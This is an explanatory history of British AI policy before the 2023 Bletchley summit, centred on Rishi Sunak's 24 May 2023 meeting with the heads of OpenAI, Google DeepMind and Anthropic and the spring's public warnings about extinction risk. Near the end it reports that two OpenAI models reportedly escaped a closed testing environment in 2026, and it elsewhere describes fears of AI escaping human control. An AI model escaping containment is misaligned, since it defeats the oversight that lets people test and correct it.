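# Rishi Sunak's 2023 meetings with AI company leaders and the origins of the Bletchley summit

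## British AI policy before May 2023

On 24 May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of three artificial intelligence companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, in Downing Street. Two weeks later his government announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. It took place that November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in Buckinghamshire, and other governments have since held follow-up summits. How far the summit can be explained by the companies asking for government action depends partly on what British ministers already thought about AI, and wanted from it, before the meeting.

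All three companies build large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. OpenAI, a San Francisco company led by Sam Altman, had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Google had created Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging one of its own research groups with DeepMind, the London laboratory that Demis Hassabis had co-founded in 2010. Hassabis ran the merged organisation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had founded the company in 2021 with other former OpenAI staff, and it released its chatbot, Claude, in March 2023.

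Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model drops out of the category when better ones appear. The British government later used the term to set the summit's scope. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who fear such a risk from AI mostly worry about future systems that escape human control or help somebody build a weapon capable of killing on a vast scale. The term does not cover less severe harms, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice.

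The companies' advocacy is also easy to confuse with their cooperation. They argued, in public and in private, that governments should act on AI risk. Once a government had decided to act, they supplied what it needed, such as their attendance or access to their models. A company's cooperation could therefore be indispensable to a summit that its advocacy had not brought about.

### The Lords' proposal of 2018

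The idea of a British AI summit predates ChatGPT. In June 2017 the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, set up a thirteen-member committee, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, to study the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. In the summary of its April 2018 report, *AI in the UK*, the committee urged the government to work with state-backed AI organisations in other leading countries and to hold a global summit, where countries would agree on shared norms for designing, developing, regulating and using AI.

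The full recommendation, number 72 of 74, was that ministers should "convene a global summit in London by the end of 2019" with all interested nations, large and small companies, academia and civil society, "on as equal a footing as possible". The summit's purpose was to create a common framework for the ethical development and deployment of AI systems, in line with existing international governance structures.

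The House of Lords committee's proposal looks a good deal like Bletchley in form, but much less like it in subject. The peers worried about prejudice in automated decisions, big technology companies hoarding data, and opaque systems in sensitive parts of life. They had discussed machines that far surpass human intelligence, but concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The national ambition was similar. In the UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee*, Clement-Jones spoke of a "unique opportunity" for Britain to lead the international community in the ethical development of AI. Committee members had visited DeepMind in September 2017, but that is weak evidence that the summit was the company's idea, and a company would not obviously lobby for an ethics framework drawn up on equal terms with civil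 society.

Theresa May's government published its reply, *AI in the UK* (2018), on 28 June 2018. It answered the summit proposal together with a more general recommendation about shaping AI on the world stage, in two paragraphs that do not mention a summit. Ministers wrote that they were taking steps to make the country a global leader on AI, and pointed to three new bodies: an AI Council, an Office for Artificial Intelligence inside government, and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. They also cited a deal with industry worth up to £0.95 billion in support. They neither accepted nor rejected the proposal, and no London summit had taken place by the end of 2019. Because ministers let the proposal drop, it is fairly weak evidence that Britain would have convened a summit without the companies' urging.

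The committee had more success with its advice on regulation, which was that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that each sector's regulators were best placed to judge its needs. The government agreed outright, and ministers still held that position five years later.

### The white paper of March 2023

The UK government published a National AI Strategy in September 2021, a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower", and in July 2022 it proposed six principles for existing regulators to apply flexibly, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). More than 130 organisations and individuals responded. The resulting white paper, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), came "after some delay", in Taylor Wessing's words. Governments use white papers to set out policy proposals, often before legislating. Michelle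 Donelan, the science and technology secretary, presented the paper to Parliament on 29 March 2023.

Under her scheme, the government would issue five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge harmful decisions. The principles would have no legal force at first. Each existing regulator would apply them to its own field and issue guidance to firms. The medicines regulator, for example, would deal with AI in medical devices, and the financial regulator with AI in banking. A team inside government would watch for risks that no single regulator covered. Later, "when parliamentary time allows", ministers expected to place a legal duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, but they would drop this plan if monitoring showed that the voluntary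 version worked. They ruled out a new AI regulator, saying it would cause "complexity and confusion", and planned no new legislation for the time being.

Ministers chose a light touch because they thought risk depends on how AI is used. On this view, a chatbot that handles customer requests for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as one used in medical diagnosis, even if the underlying technology is the same. This is sensible for most of the harms ministers had in mind. Their illustrative list included fake pornographic videos, a credit-scoring tool that treats people differently by race or gender, an AI assistant that recommends a dangerous activity, disinformation, and low-skilled hackers who use language models to write phishing emails. But an approach that sorts dangers by use does not easily cover those that come from the model itself, regardless of who deploys it or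 why, and people who worry about frontier AI tend to describe dangers of this kind.

The white paper does not define frontier AI. Its nearest equivalent is "foundation model", a model trained on a vast quantity of data and adaptable to many tasks, which is a wider category because it includes weak models as well as strong ones. The UK government acknowledged that large language models, a type of foundation model, were unlikely to fall squarely within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one could quickly spread to every product built on it. It nonetheless concluded that "it would be premature to take specific regulatory action in response to foundation models". It said that acting would risk stifling innovation and that placing too much responsibility on the models' developers would also hamper it, and it left legal liability unchanged.

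Ministers offered monitoring instead. Language models would be a "core focus" of the central team's work. The government also floated a stronger measure, tracking the computing power used to train models, which could involve "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". This suggestion appeared in a case study, with a consultation question attached, and was far from a commitment. But it would have applied to the model rather than its use, which conflicted with the logic of the rest of the document.

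The white paper mentions existential risk once, in a box explaining why the government wanted a central team to assess AI risks across the whole economy. The team would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" and AI biosecurity risks. (Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.) The white paper does not define the term, estimate the probability or set out a plan for what to do if the team found something alarming. The next paragraph of the box states that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk". Ministers promised a first version of all the central functions, and a draft register of AI risks, twelve months or more after publication.

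British officials had already mentioned existential risk from AI in a policy document in March 2023, so the three chief executives cannot have introduced the government to the idea that May. The mention is almost no evidence of the government's priorities, however.

It is harder to say where officials got the idea, but the footnotes suggest that they were reading fairly widely. They cited a submission from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for the proposal on computing power, and a 2021 paper by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, on how governments might monitor AI development. They cited Anthropic again, along with Conjecture, a London start-up, for research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The footnotes show that someone in the department had come across this work, but they don't show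 that it changed anyone's mind. Still, officials had cited Anthropic, one of the three companies, before its chief executive met the prime minister, which makes it harder to separate the government's own thinking from what it had picked up from developers.

Ministers wanted Britain to "lead the global conversation" on regulating foundation models. They proposed to do this through existing bodies: the OECD, the G7 (chaired by Japan in 2023), the Council of Europe, UNESCO, the standards organisations and the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of 29 countries. Their plans did not include a summit in Britain.

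The government invited comments on these proposals until 21 June 2023, so the consultation was still open when Sunak met the three chief executives and when he announced the summit.

### The Taskforce

The other policy in place that spring was the Foundation Model Taskforce. The government first announced it in March in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update to its foreign and defence strategy. The white paper included a paragraph on the taskforce, about building British capability and harnessing the technology's benefits. On 24 April 2023, Sunak and Donelan announced a first £100 million for it, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. This was in addition to about £900 million for a new supercomputer and other computing facilities.

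Ministers modelled the new body on the taskforce that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. It would bring together people from government and industry and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Its two main jobs were to build "sovereign" capability, so that the country would not depend wholly on others for an important technology, and to get foundation models into wide use. Adoption would start with public services, where ministers expected the first pilots within six months. The money was to go into infrastructure and public procurement. Ministers justified the spending almost entirely on economic grounds, citing research suggesting that broad adoption could triple the rate of national productivity growth and a prediction that the technology would raise global GDP by 7 per cent over a decade.

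Safety was also prominent in the announcement. The UK government wanted Britain to act as a "global standard bearer for AI safety". Donelan went further, calling the safety and reliability of these systems the greatest capability the country could develop, and said the Taskforce would prioritise it. Her reason was that the public and business needed to trust the technology enough to adopt it. The announcement does not mention extinction or loss of control. The emphasis changed in June, when ministers chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair and, in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, tied the job to the coming summit.

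Until then, Matt Clifford, chair of the government's new agency for high-risk research, was the interim adviser to Sunak and Donelan on setting up the Taskforce. So before the May meeting, Sunak already had an adviser on foundation models and a Taskforce on the subject, which had funding and answered to him.

### Sunak's position in early 2023

Sunak had become prime minister in October 2022, the third person to hold the office that year, after Liz Truss's unfunded tax cuts unsettled the financial markets and ended her premiership within weeks. Inflation was around 10 per cent, and in January 2023 the International Monetary Fund forecast that Britain's output would shrink by 0.6 per cent over the year, the only fall it expected in the G7. That month, Sunak made growth one of his five promises to voters. The Taskforce announcement in April referred directly to that promise, so in this case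 the link between his economic troubles and his AI policy is documented.

Donelan also linked the policy to Brexit. In her foreword to the white paper, she wrote that "having exited the European Union we are free to establish a regulatory approach" of Britain's own, and she presented the lighter regime as a reason for foreign AI companies to set up in the country. The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, a much more detailed law, and Britain no longer had a vote on it. Respondents to the 2022 proposals had already warned ministers that companies selling in several markets might simply conform to the strictest rules, wherever those came from. If so, lighter rules at home would win Britain little influence abroad. It would have to gain that influence another way, and a middle-sized country can do so by hosting other governments, though this is an inference and ministers did not make the argument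 in the white paper.

Sunak's interest in technology was well known. He had taken a business degree at Stanford, in Silicon Valley, and had worked in finance in California before he entered Parliament. In February 2023 he created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Donelan ran, giving the subject its own seat in the cabinet. He also had little time, because the law required a general election by January 2025 and his Conservative Party trailed Labour by about twenty points in the polls.

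Sunak's position gave him good reasons to want an international success in AI soon, but those reasons did not favour a focus on safety in particular, let alone on human extinction. An investment conference would have suited his promise of growth at least as well, and what his ministers published in March and April reads much more like preparation for one.

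## The public warnings of March to May 2023

On 29 March 2023, the day Donelan presented the white paper, the press was reporting that more than 1,000 technologists wanted AI companies to stop training larger models. Five more public warnings followed over the next nine weeks. Outsiders, not the three companies, issued the first three. Several people contributed to more than one warning, but the warnings were not a single campaign, because the people issuing them wanted quite different things from governments.

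### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, dated 22 March. The institute is a non-profit that Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to set up. Fortune (2023) described it as among the most vocal groups calling for more regulation of AI. The letter's main demand was that companies stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

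The signatories also wanted developers to work with policymakers on measures including new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, independent auditing, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the organisers did not want to halt all AI research or take existing products off the market. Their proposals still differed sharply from the white paper, in which ministers had ruled out a new AI regulator.

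Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the open letter. Yoshua Bengio, the scientific director of the Quebec research institute Mila, also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. He is one of three researchers who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, lists several signatories with British ties: the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the investor Ian Hogarth. The heads of the three companies did not sign, and few of their staff did.

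Although outsiders wrote the pause letter, it borrowed an argument from OpenAI. The company had recently said publicly that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and that the most advanced projects might have to agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. The letter quoted this and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

The letter reached Parliament without the companies' help. Ritchie and colleagues report that Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited it in a Commons debate on a data protection bill and argued that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. Collins was a backbencher and did not speak for the government, but his speech shows that a British politician could pick up the concern from the news.

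### Hogarth's essay and Hinton's resignation

In mid-April the Financial Times published "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", an essay by Hogarth, who later chaired the Taskforce. He ran none of the three companies, but he invested in AI start-ups in Europe and the United States and co-wrote the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field. By "God-like AI" he meant a system that might be beyond human control or understanding and could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race" (quoted in Longreads, 2023). He urged companies to invest more in alignment research, collaborate instead of competing, and be open to some government oversight.

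Hogarth was more specific about what politicians should do. According to a column that Today in the Markets republished, he wanted legislators to question the heads of AI laboratories under oath about safety risks. He also proposed an international agency to research artificial general intelligence, modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. The shared project was meant to end the race between private companies. Governments would have to negotiate with one another to create such an agency, so Hogarth's essay is closer to the idea of the Bletchley summit than the pause letter is.

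In early May, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton is British and shared the Turing Award with Bengio. In 2012 he and his students at the University of Toronto had built an image-recognition system that far outperformed its competitors and showed researchers around the world how promising neural networks were. He said he had resigned so that he could speak more freely about the harms AI might do, and that he had some regrets about his life's work.

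Hinton did not issue a list of demands when he resigned. According to Fortune (2023), he told CNN that month that he had not signed the pause letter either. He added credibility to the warnings, since a politician could hardly dismiss him as ignorant of the technology or as promoting his employer's products.

### OpenAI's testimony and its proposal for an agency

Sam Altman's testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee on 16 May was the first of the six warnings to come from one of the companies. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he told the senators, and he asked governments to intervene with regulation. The New York Times journalist Kevin Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that Altman also supported requiring the makers of the largest and most advanced models to obtain a government licence. Licensing is milder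 than a six-month pause on training larger models, because a company that satisfies the government can carry on.

Altman was speaking to US lawmakers about domestic rules. He and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had also met President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris earlier that month to discuss regulation, so Britain was one of several governments the companies were talking to.

Six days later, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They defined superintelligence as future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations, and they gave existential risk as a reason to act in advance.

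Altman and his co-authors made three proposals. First, the leading developers should coordinate, either by joining a project that major governments set up or by agreeing to limit how much the capability of the most advanced models grows each year. Second, the world would eventually need an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new authority would cover any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how companies deployed their models. Third, there should be more research into how to make a superintelligence safe.

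They also suggested setting up the agency gradually. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of the rules it might one day impose, individual countries could then put those rules into effect, and the international body would follow.

In the post, OpenAI also said that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. It considered the risks of existing systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies, and thought society's likely responses to them were appropriate. It rejected stopping development altogether because that would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might not work anyway. On this last point, OpenAI was much closer to the British government than to the signatories of the pause letter.

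### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the organisers had avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that would dilute the message. They wanted a text that experts could sign even if they disagreed about the nature of the risks or the remedy. Neither man's account establishes who wrote the final wording, but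 the statement originated with an academic and a non-profit, and the companies' leaders signed it.

The organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then went to several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed it. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then voiced their concerns only in private. That doesn't describe Altman well, since he had told the Senate two weeks earlier that the technology could go quite wrong.

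It is harder to say when the three chief executives signed. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, describes an email in which the Future of Life Institute asked a man who had signed the pause letter to sign the extinction statement too, citing the involvement of Bengio, Hinton and Amodei. The email arrived two months after he signed the letter, so around the end of May, which suggests that Amodei had probably agreed to sign at least a little before publication. For Altman and Hassabis, the only firm date is 30 May, by which time their names were on the list. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) explains that the organisers verified signatures by email or personal contact, but it gives no dates.

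Sunak met the three men on 24 May. The organisers may well have been collecting signatures by then, but there is no good evidence that any of the three had already signed. The statement was published six days after the meeting and about a week before the summit was announced. Press coverage of it therefore cannot have prompted the meeting, whatever the participants said about the statement in private. The coverage could still have influenced Sunak's decision to announce a summit, if he had not already made up his mind.

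The list of signatories was probably the most persuasive part of the statement. It included Bengio and Russell, Microsoft's chief technology officer, a former president of Estonia, and professors from Chinese universities. TIME's *AI Is as Risky as Pandemics and Nuclear War, Top CEOs Say* pointed out that the heads of the leading companies, who had not signed the pause letter, signed this time. Fortune (2023) noted that Musk and Wozniak were not among the signatories at the launch. None of Meta's leaders signed, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had already dismissed warnings of existential risk.

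### Whether anyone asked for a summit

None of the six warnings included a call for a summit, and they did not share a common programme. The pause letter's signatories wanted a halt that OpenAI's leaders thought impractical. Hogarth wanted an international body to do the research, while OpenAI wanted one to inspect the companies doing it. The extinction statement did not commit its signatories to any policy, so both supporters of a pause and chief executives of companies that had no intention of pausing could sign it.

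Several of the proposals imply diplomacy. Governments cannot create a nuclear-style inspectorate without talking to each other, and Hendrycks said in the press release that reducing the risk of extinction "will require global action". Those talks could begin at a meeting of heads of government, but they could also begin at the G7, which was due to discuss technical standards for AI that same week, or in a negotiation at the United Nations. The people making the proposals were mostly focused on other venues. Altman testified in Washington, and the extinction statement's release coincided with a meeting of American and European Union officials in Sweden, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*.

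If the companies asked Britain to hold a summit, they did so in private. Ritchie and colleagues report that the three chief executives argued for a British-led summit when they met Sunak, but only evidence about the meeting itself can support that claim. The public warnings support a weaker claim, that by the end of May a prime minister could respectably raise the subject of extinction from AI, and that the companies and many academics had helped make this possible.

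### The dispute over motive

The companies' motives do not settle whether their advocacy led to the summit, because a cynical warning can persuade a government as well as a sincere one. Their motives do matter to anyone worried about regulatory capture, in which public policy comes to serve the firms it is meant to govern. On the day the extinction statement came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) already discussed whether it was a marketing ploy.

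Critics mostly argue that talk of extinction distracted from harm AI was already causing. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, says that existential risk often overshadowed many existing harms in policy debates, which weakened efforts to hold companies accountable under laws already in force. It adds that most of the safety work that followed was voluntary and led by industry, and that it strengthened the companies' ties with government. In May 2023, The Logic reported a similar worry that fears closer to science fiction would draw attention away from real-world harms.

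OpenAI's own post gives this criticism some support. It called for strict international control of systems that did not yet exist, but described society's likely approach to the models OpenAI was already selling as about right. OpenAI could have written this to steer regulators away from its current products, or because it sincerely believed future systems would be far more dangerous, and the text does not show which.

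Some critics instead accused large companies of welcoming heavy regulation because they can afford to comply and small competitors cannot. This accusation fits the post less well. Its proposal would have exempted everybody below the threshold, so the cost would have fallen first on OpenAI and its closest rivals. A licence could still have protected those companies from anyone trying to catch up with them, but it would have had little effect on most start-ups.

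Defenders reply that the companies did not invent the concern. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, wrote in 1965 about the need to control a machine that could design better machines than people could. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the subject, *Superintelligence*, in the same year. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Krueger told the Canadian committee that he was already worried in 2012, when researchers feared that raising the subject would damage their careers, so those who raised it then were unlikely to be seeking commercial advantage.

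The defenders are right about the academics. Hinton gave up a post at Google, and Bengio had signed a letter asking the companies to stop. Their signatures show that the concern was real and that informed people held it independently, but they don't explain why a chief executive chose to endorse it in May 2023. Altman may have fully believed the statement and also seen that it suited OpenAI. Hendrycks answered the complaint about existing harms by saying that societies can manage several risks at once, and he listed bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among those that need attention. His reply is reasonable in principle, but ministers have limited time, and AI Now objected to how they used it.

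The companies' responses to specific legislation are better evidence than their statements, and OpenAI's record is poor. DW reported that before the extinction statement appeared, Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe, saying the EU's AI Act went too far, and had then partly withdrawn the threat. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest companies for a narrow class of the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. AI Now Institute researchers point out that OpenAI lobbied against the bill only fifteen months after Altman called regulation "essential".

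The Californian case is the more damaging of the two, because SB 1047 dealt with roughly the category of AI that Altman had said governments should regulate, whereas the EU's law also covered many ordinary uses. OpenAI had asked for regulation in general terms and then fought a fairly modest example of it. Critics can fairly cite that as evidence for their view, although a company can prefer national or international rules to a state law without being hypocritical.

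Anthropic's record is mixed. It first opposed SB 1047, and then Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he added that the company was not certain of this. AI Now regards Anthropic's handling of the bill as foot-dragging. But Future of Life Institute (2025) records show Amodei and his company still warning about extreme risks in 2025, including in a post that called that year's Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for more urgency. By then the Trump administration was treating regulation as a way to lose a race with China, so the warnings were unlikely to gain Anthropic political support in Washington. That is decent evidence of sincerity, though speaking up burdens a company less than a binding law would. The critics' evidence is mainly about OpenAI and Anthropic and reveals little about Google DeepMind.

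The companies' staff have also continued to raise the alarm, sometimes against their employers. Sutskever, who co-wrote the post on superintelligence, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 amid disputes over how much priority safety should get. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). They did so after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment. Many of the signatories stood to lose money from a slowdown, so a marketing campaign begun in 2023 is a poor explanation for their signatures.

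## The Downing Street meeting of 24 May 2023

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak on the evening of Wednesday 24 May, The Independent reported that night. No minutes are public, so the main sources on the meeting are a joint statement from the same day, a one-line entry in a register of the prime minister's meetings, and an account that TIME published almost twenty months later.

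### Who came, and who asked for the meeting

Chloe Smith, who was covering Donelan's maternity leave as technology secretary, joined Sunak and the three chief executives, according to UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), which contains the joint statement. Sunak's chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, also attended, according to UK Government's *Advice Letter Liam Booth Smith External Affairs Anthropic*. This later letter, about his move to an external affairs role at Anthropic, places him at a meeting of the prime minister "and officials" with the three men. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) adds that the chief executives brought some of their advisers. None of these sources names the other officials or the advisers.

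Sunak himself later took a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic, according to the *Advice Letter* (2025) from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then vetted the jobs former ministers took. Two of the three people named on the British side have therefore since gone to work for Anthropic, one of the companies at the meeting. This is not evidence that either man favoured Anthropic in 2023, but it is a reason to treat their later recollections with some care.

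A written answer to Parliament casts slight doubt on the list of attendees. Scully (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told MPs that "the Prime Minister and I" had met the three companies in May. Paul Scully was a junior minister in Smith's department, and the department's register of ministers' meetings, DSIT (2023), records him discussing semiconductors on the 24th. The question was addressed to Smith, so a civil servant probably drafted the reply in her voice and it went out under his name.

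It is unclear who first proposed the meeting. According to Verdict, the chief executives came by invitation to discuss the risks of AI, and Fox Business' *British Prime Minister, AI company leaders vow to work together* describes Sunak as their host. But Downing Street issues the invitation even when a company has asked for the meeting. ITPro Today's *OpenAI, Alphabet CEOs on EU Tour to Tout Governance* described the three men, along with Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company Alphabet, as on something like a European tour of governments at the time, so Sunak's staff may have invited them because they were nearby, or the companies may have put London on their itinerary.

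Verdict, citing the Financial Times, reported that British officials spoke after the meeting of regulating less harshly than the "draconian" EU but more strictly than the "blasé" United States. Nobody recorded the companies' aims for the meeting. That week, however, Pichai was negotiating a voluntary agreement on AI practices with Thierry Breton, the EU's industry chief, as ITPro Today reported. Altman threatened to pull OpenAI out of the EU the day after he met Sunak. Whatever they believed about the risk of extinction, companies facing a detailed law in Brussels also had good reason to build relations with a government that planned no new law for the time being.

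### The joint statement

Downing Street called the text a joint statement, but it reads like a press release about Sunak. He "made clear", "set out" and "outlined" things, while the chief executives, always mentioned as a group, discussed, agreed and committed. It quotes none of them. They presumably approved the wording, but the statement is better evidence of what the government wanted to announce than of what the companies argued for.

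It opens with Sunak's view that AI is the defining technology of the age and could transform humanity for the better, provided that guardrails give the public confidence in it. Donelan had argued for safety in much the same way in April. Sunak then said that regulation would have to keep pace with the technology. The UK Government presented the white paper's "agile response" as the way to do this, so official domestic policy did not change that evening.

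In the statement's best-known phrase, in the fifth paragraph, Sunak and the chief executives discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The Guardian reported that No 10 had acknowledged existential risk from AI for the first time. The white paper had already mentioned existential risks in March, so this was at most a first for the prime minister's own office. Even so, a statement in Sunak's name gave the idea more prominence than a box in a consultation document. The wording does not show who raised the subject, how likely anyone thought such a disaster was, or whether Sunak shared the worry.

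The same paragraph refers to "voluntary actions that labs are considering to manage the risks", but it does not list the actions, set a deadline or commit the labs to taking any of them. There is also no mention of model access, although TIME reports that the companies agreed to it at this meeting. Eight days earlier, Altman had told American senators that he supported compulsory licences for the most advanced models, but the statement does not record him repeating this to Sunak.

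They also discussed "possible avenues for international collaboration on AI safety and regulation". The phrase is broad enough to include the inspection agency that OpenAI had proposed two days before, a code of conduct, or a conference. It is the closest the press release comes to mentioning a summit. The absence of the word "summit" is weak evidence that nobody raised one, because a government planning to announce a summit later would have left it out.

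The statement attributes the claim to British leadership to Sunak alone, in a separate paragraph. He told his visitors that AI safety would increasingly be an international endeavour, as the G7 had agreed (its leaders had met in Hiroshima the previous weekend), and that Britain was "well placed to lead the international discussion" about guardrails. The white paper had set out a similar ambition for foundation models. Sunak now applied it to safety, but still planned to build on work in existing international forums. The chief executives may well have encouraged him, but the statement does not show that they did.

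The chief executives agreed to work closely with the Taskforce "to deliver this", where "this" refers to the previous sentence in the source, about using AI to improve public services and results for the public. Read literally, their most specific promise was about adopting AI. The UK Government added that the Taskforce would develop approaches to safety that would inform international ones. Safety had already been prominent when ministers announced the Taskforce's funding in April, but the safety work now had a diplomatic purpose.

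The companies also agreed to help the government make sure that "our approach responds to the speed of innovations" in Britain and abroad. This wording is vague enough to support two readings. Anyone worried about regulatory capture could object that the firms were getting a say in the policy meant to govern them. A more charitable reading is that officials needed information about the technology and the companies had most of it.

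### TIME's account of the conversation

Billy Perrigo of TIME gives the only detailed account of the meeting. After a photograph in Sunak's private office, the visitors moved to the cabinet room next door and sat at its long table, facing Sunak and his officials. They talked politely about what AI could do for the British economy. Then Sunak surprised the visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks, and asked why they had signed a declaration that he found worrying. According to Perrigo, Sunak also invited them to the planned summit.

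The visitors' surprise is hard to take at face value. Altman had spent much of the previous fortnight talking about risk in public. The UK Government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2023* (2023) gives the purpose of the meeting as a roundtable on "the risks and opportunities from frontier AI development", and records DeepMind discussing nearly the same subject with Sunak a month earlier. Officials may have worded these entries after the event, since the current version of the register dates from October 2023, when the government preferred the term "frontier AI", which the joint statement does not use. But Hassabis, at least, can hardly have expected a conversation only about growth. Perhaps the visitors were surprised that a prime minister who had made growth one of his five promises pressed them on the dangers himself.

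If Sunak raised the subject himself, it seems less likely that the companies had talked him into worrying. There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. Perrigo was writing about the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the Taskforce, and if his unnamed sources were British officials, they had an interest in showing the government in charge. Even in this version, Sunak was responding to a warning that the chief executives had signed, so their advocacy had still reached him.

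### The declaration and its date

TIME describes the declaration as arguing that AI was "as risky as pandemics or nuclear war". That description fits the extinction statement, published on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The declaration is the only point in the account of the meeting for which Perrigo cites "two people with knowledge of the meeting", who were not necessarily in the room.

Sunak could have known about the statement before it came out. The organisers were probably collecting signatures by the time of the meeting. Hinton, one of the first people they approached, met Smith on 10 May, according to DSIT, and discussed AI risks with Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, on 18 May, according to Cabinet Office (2023). He or the chief executives' staff could have told the government about the statement. But there is no evidence that anyone did, and Sunak could have asked the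 question as reported only if all three men had signed by 24 May and he had heard about it.

Another possibility is that the sources confused two conversations. They were recalling events from well over a year before, and Sunak kept referring to the statement afterwards. He quoted its sentence about extinction in a speech on 26 October 2023 (UK Government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023), as the Jersey Evening Post reported. Someone who had heard him talk about the statement that summer or autumn could easily have misremembered the conversation as taking place in May. Two people would have had to make the same mistake, which counts against this explanation. But they may have discussed their recollections with each other, or they may have described a vaguer question about the companies' warnings, which Perrigo then matched to the best-known warning.

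The other public texts from that spring are poor matches. None of the three men signed the pause letter. OpenAI's post on superintelligence, published two days before the meeting, compared AI with nuclear technology, but Altman was the only one of the three who helped write it. An unpublished letter is possible, though nobody has reported one.

A merged memory is probably the best explanation by a small margin, because it requires only ordinary forgetfulness. A dated email from the organisers could show that the three had signed in time, and an official's note of the meeting could show what Sunak asked. Without either, the story is poor evidence that Sunak was already thinking about the extinction statement on 24 May. The rest of the account doesn't depend on this story, since the joint statement confirms that existential threats were discussed.

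### Sunak's other meetings with AI companies

The British government publishes quarterly lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. UK Government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, January to March 2023* (2023) and the register for the following quarter contain these entries for companies that build advanced AI models, leaving out general business events:

| Date in 2023 | Who met Sunak | Recorded purpose |
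|---|---|---|
| 13 February | OpenAI | Uses of AI in public services, with a demonstration of a multimodal language model |
| 24 April | DeepMind | Opportunities and risks of frontier AI, and Britain's role in developing it |
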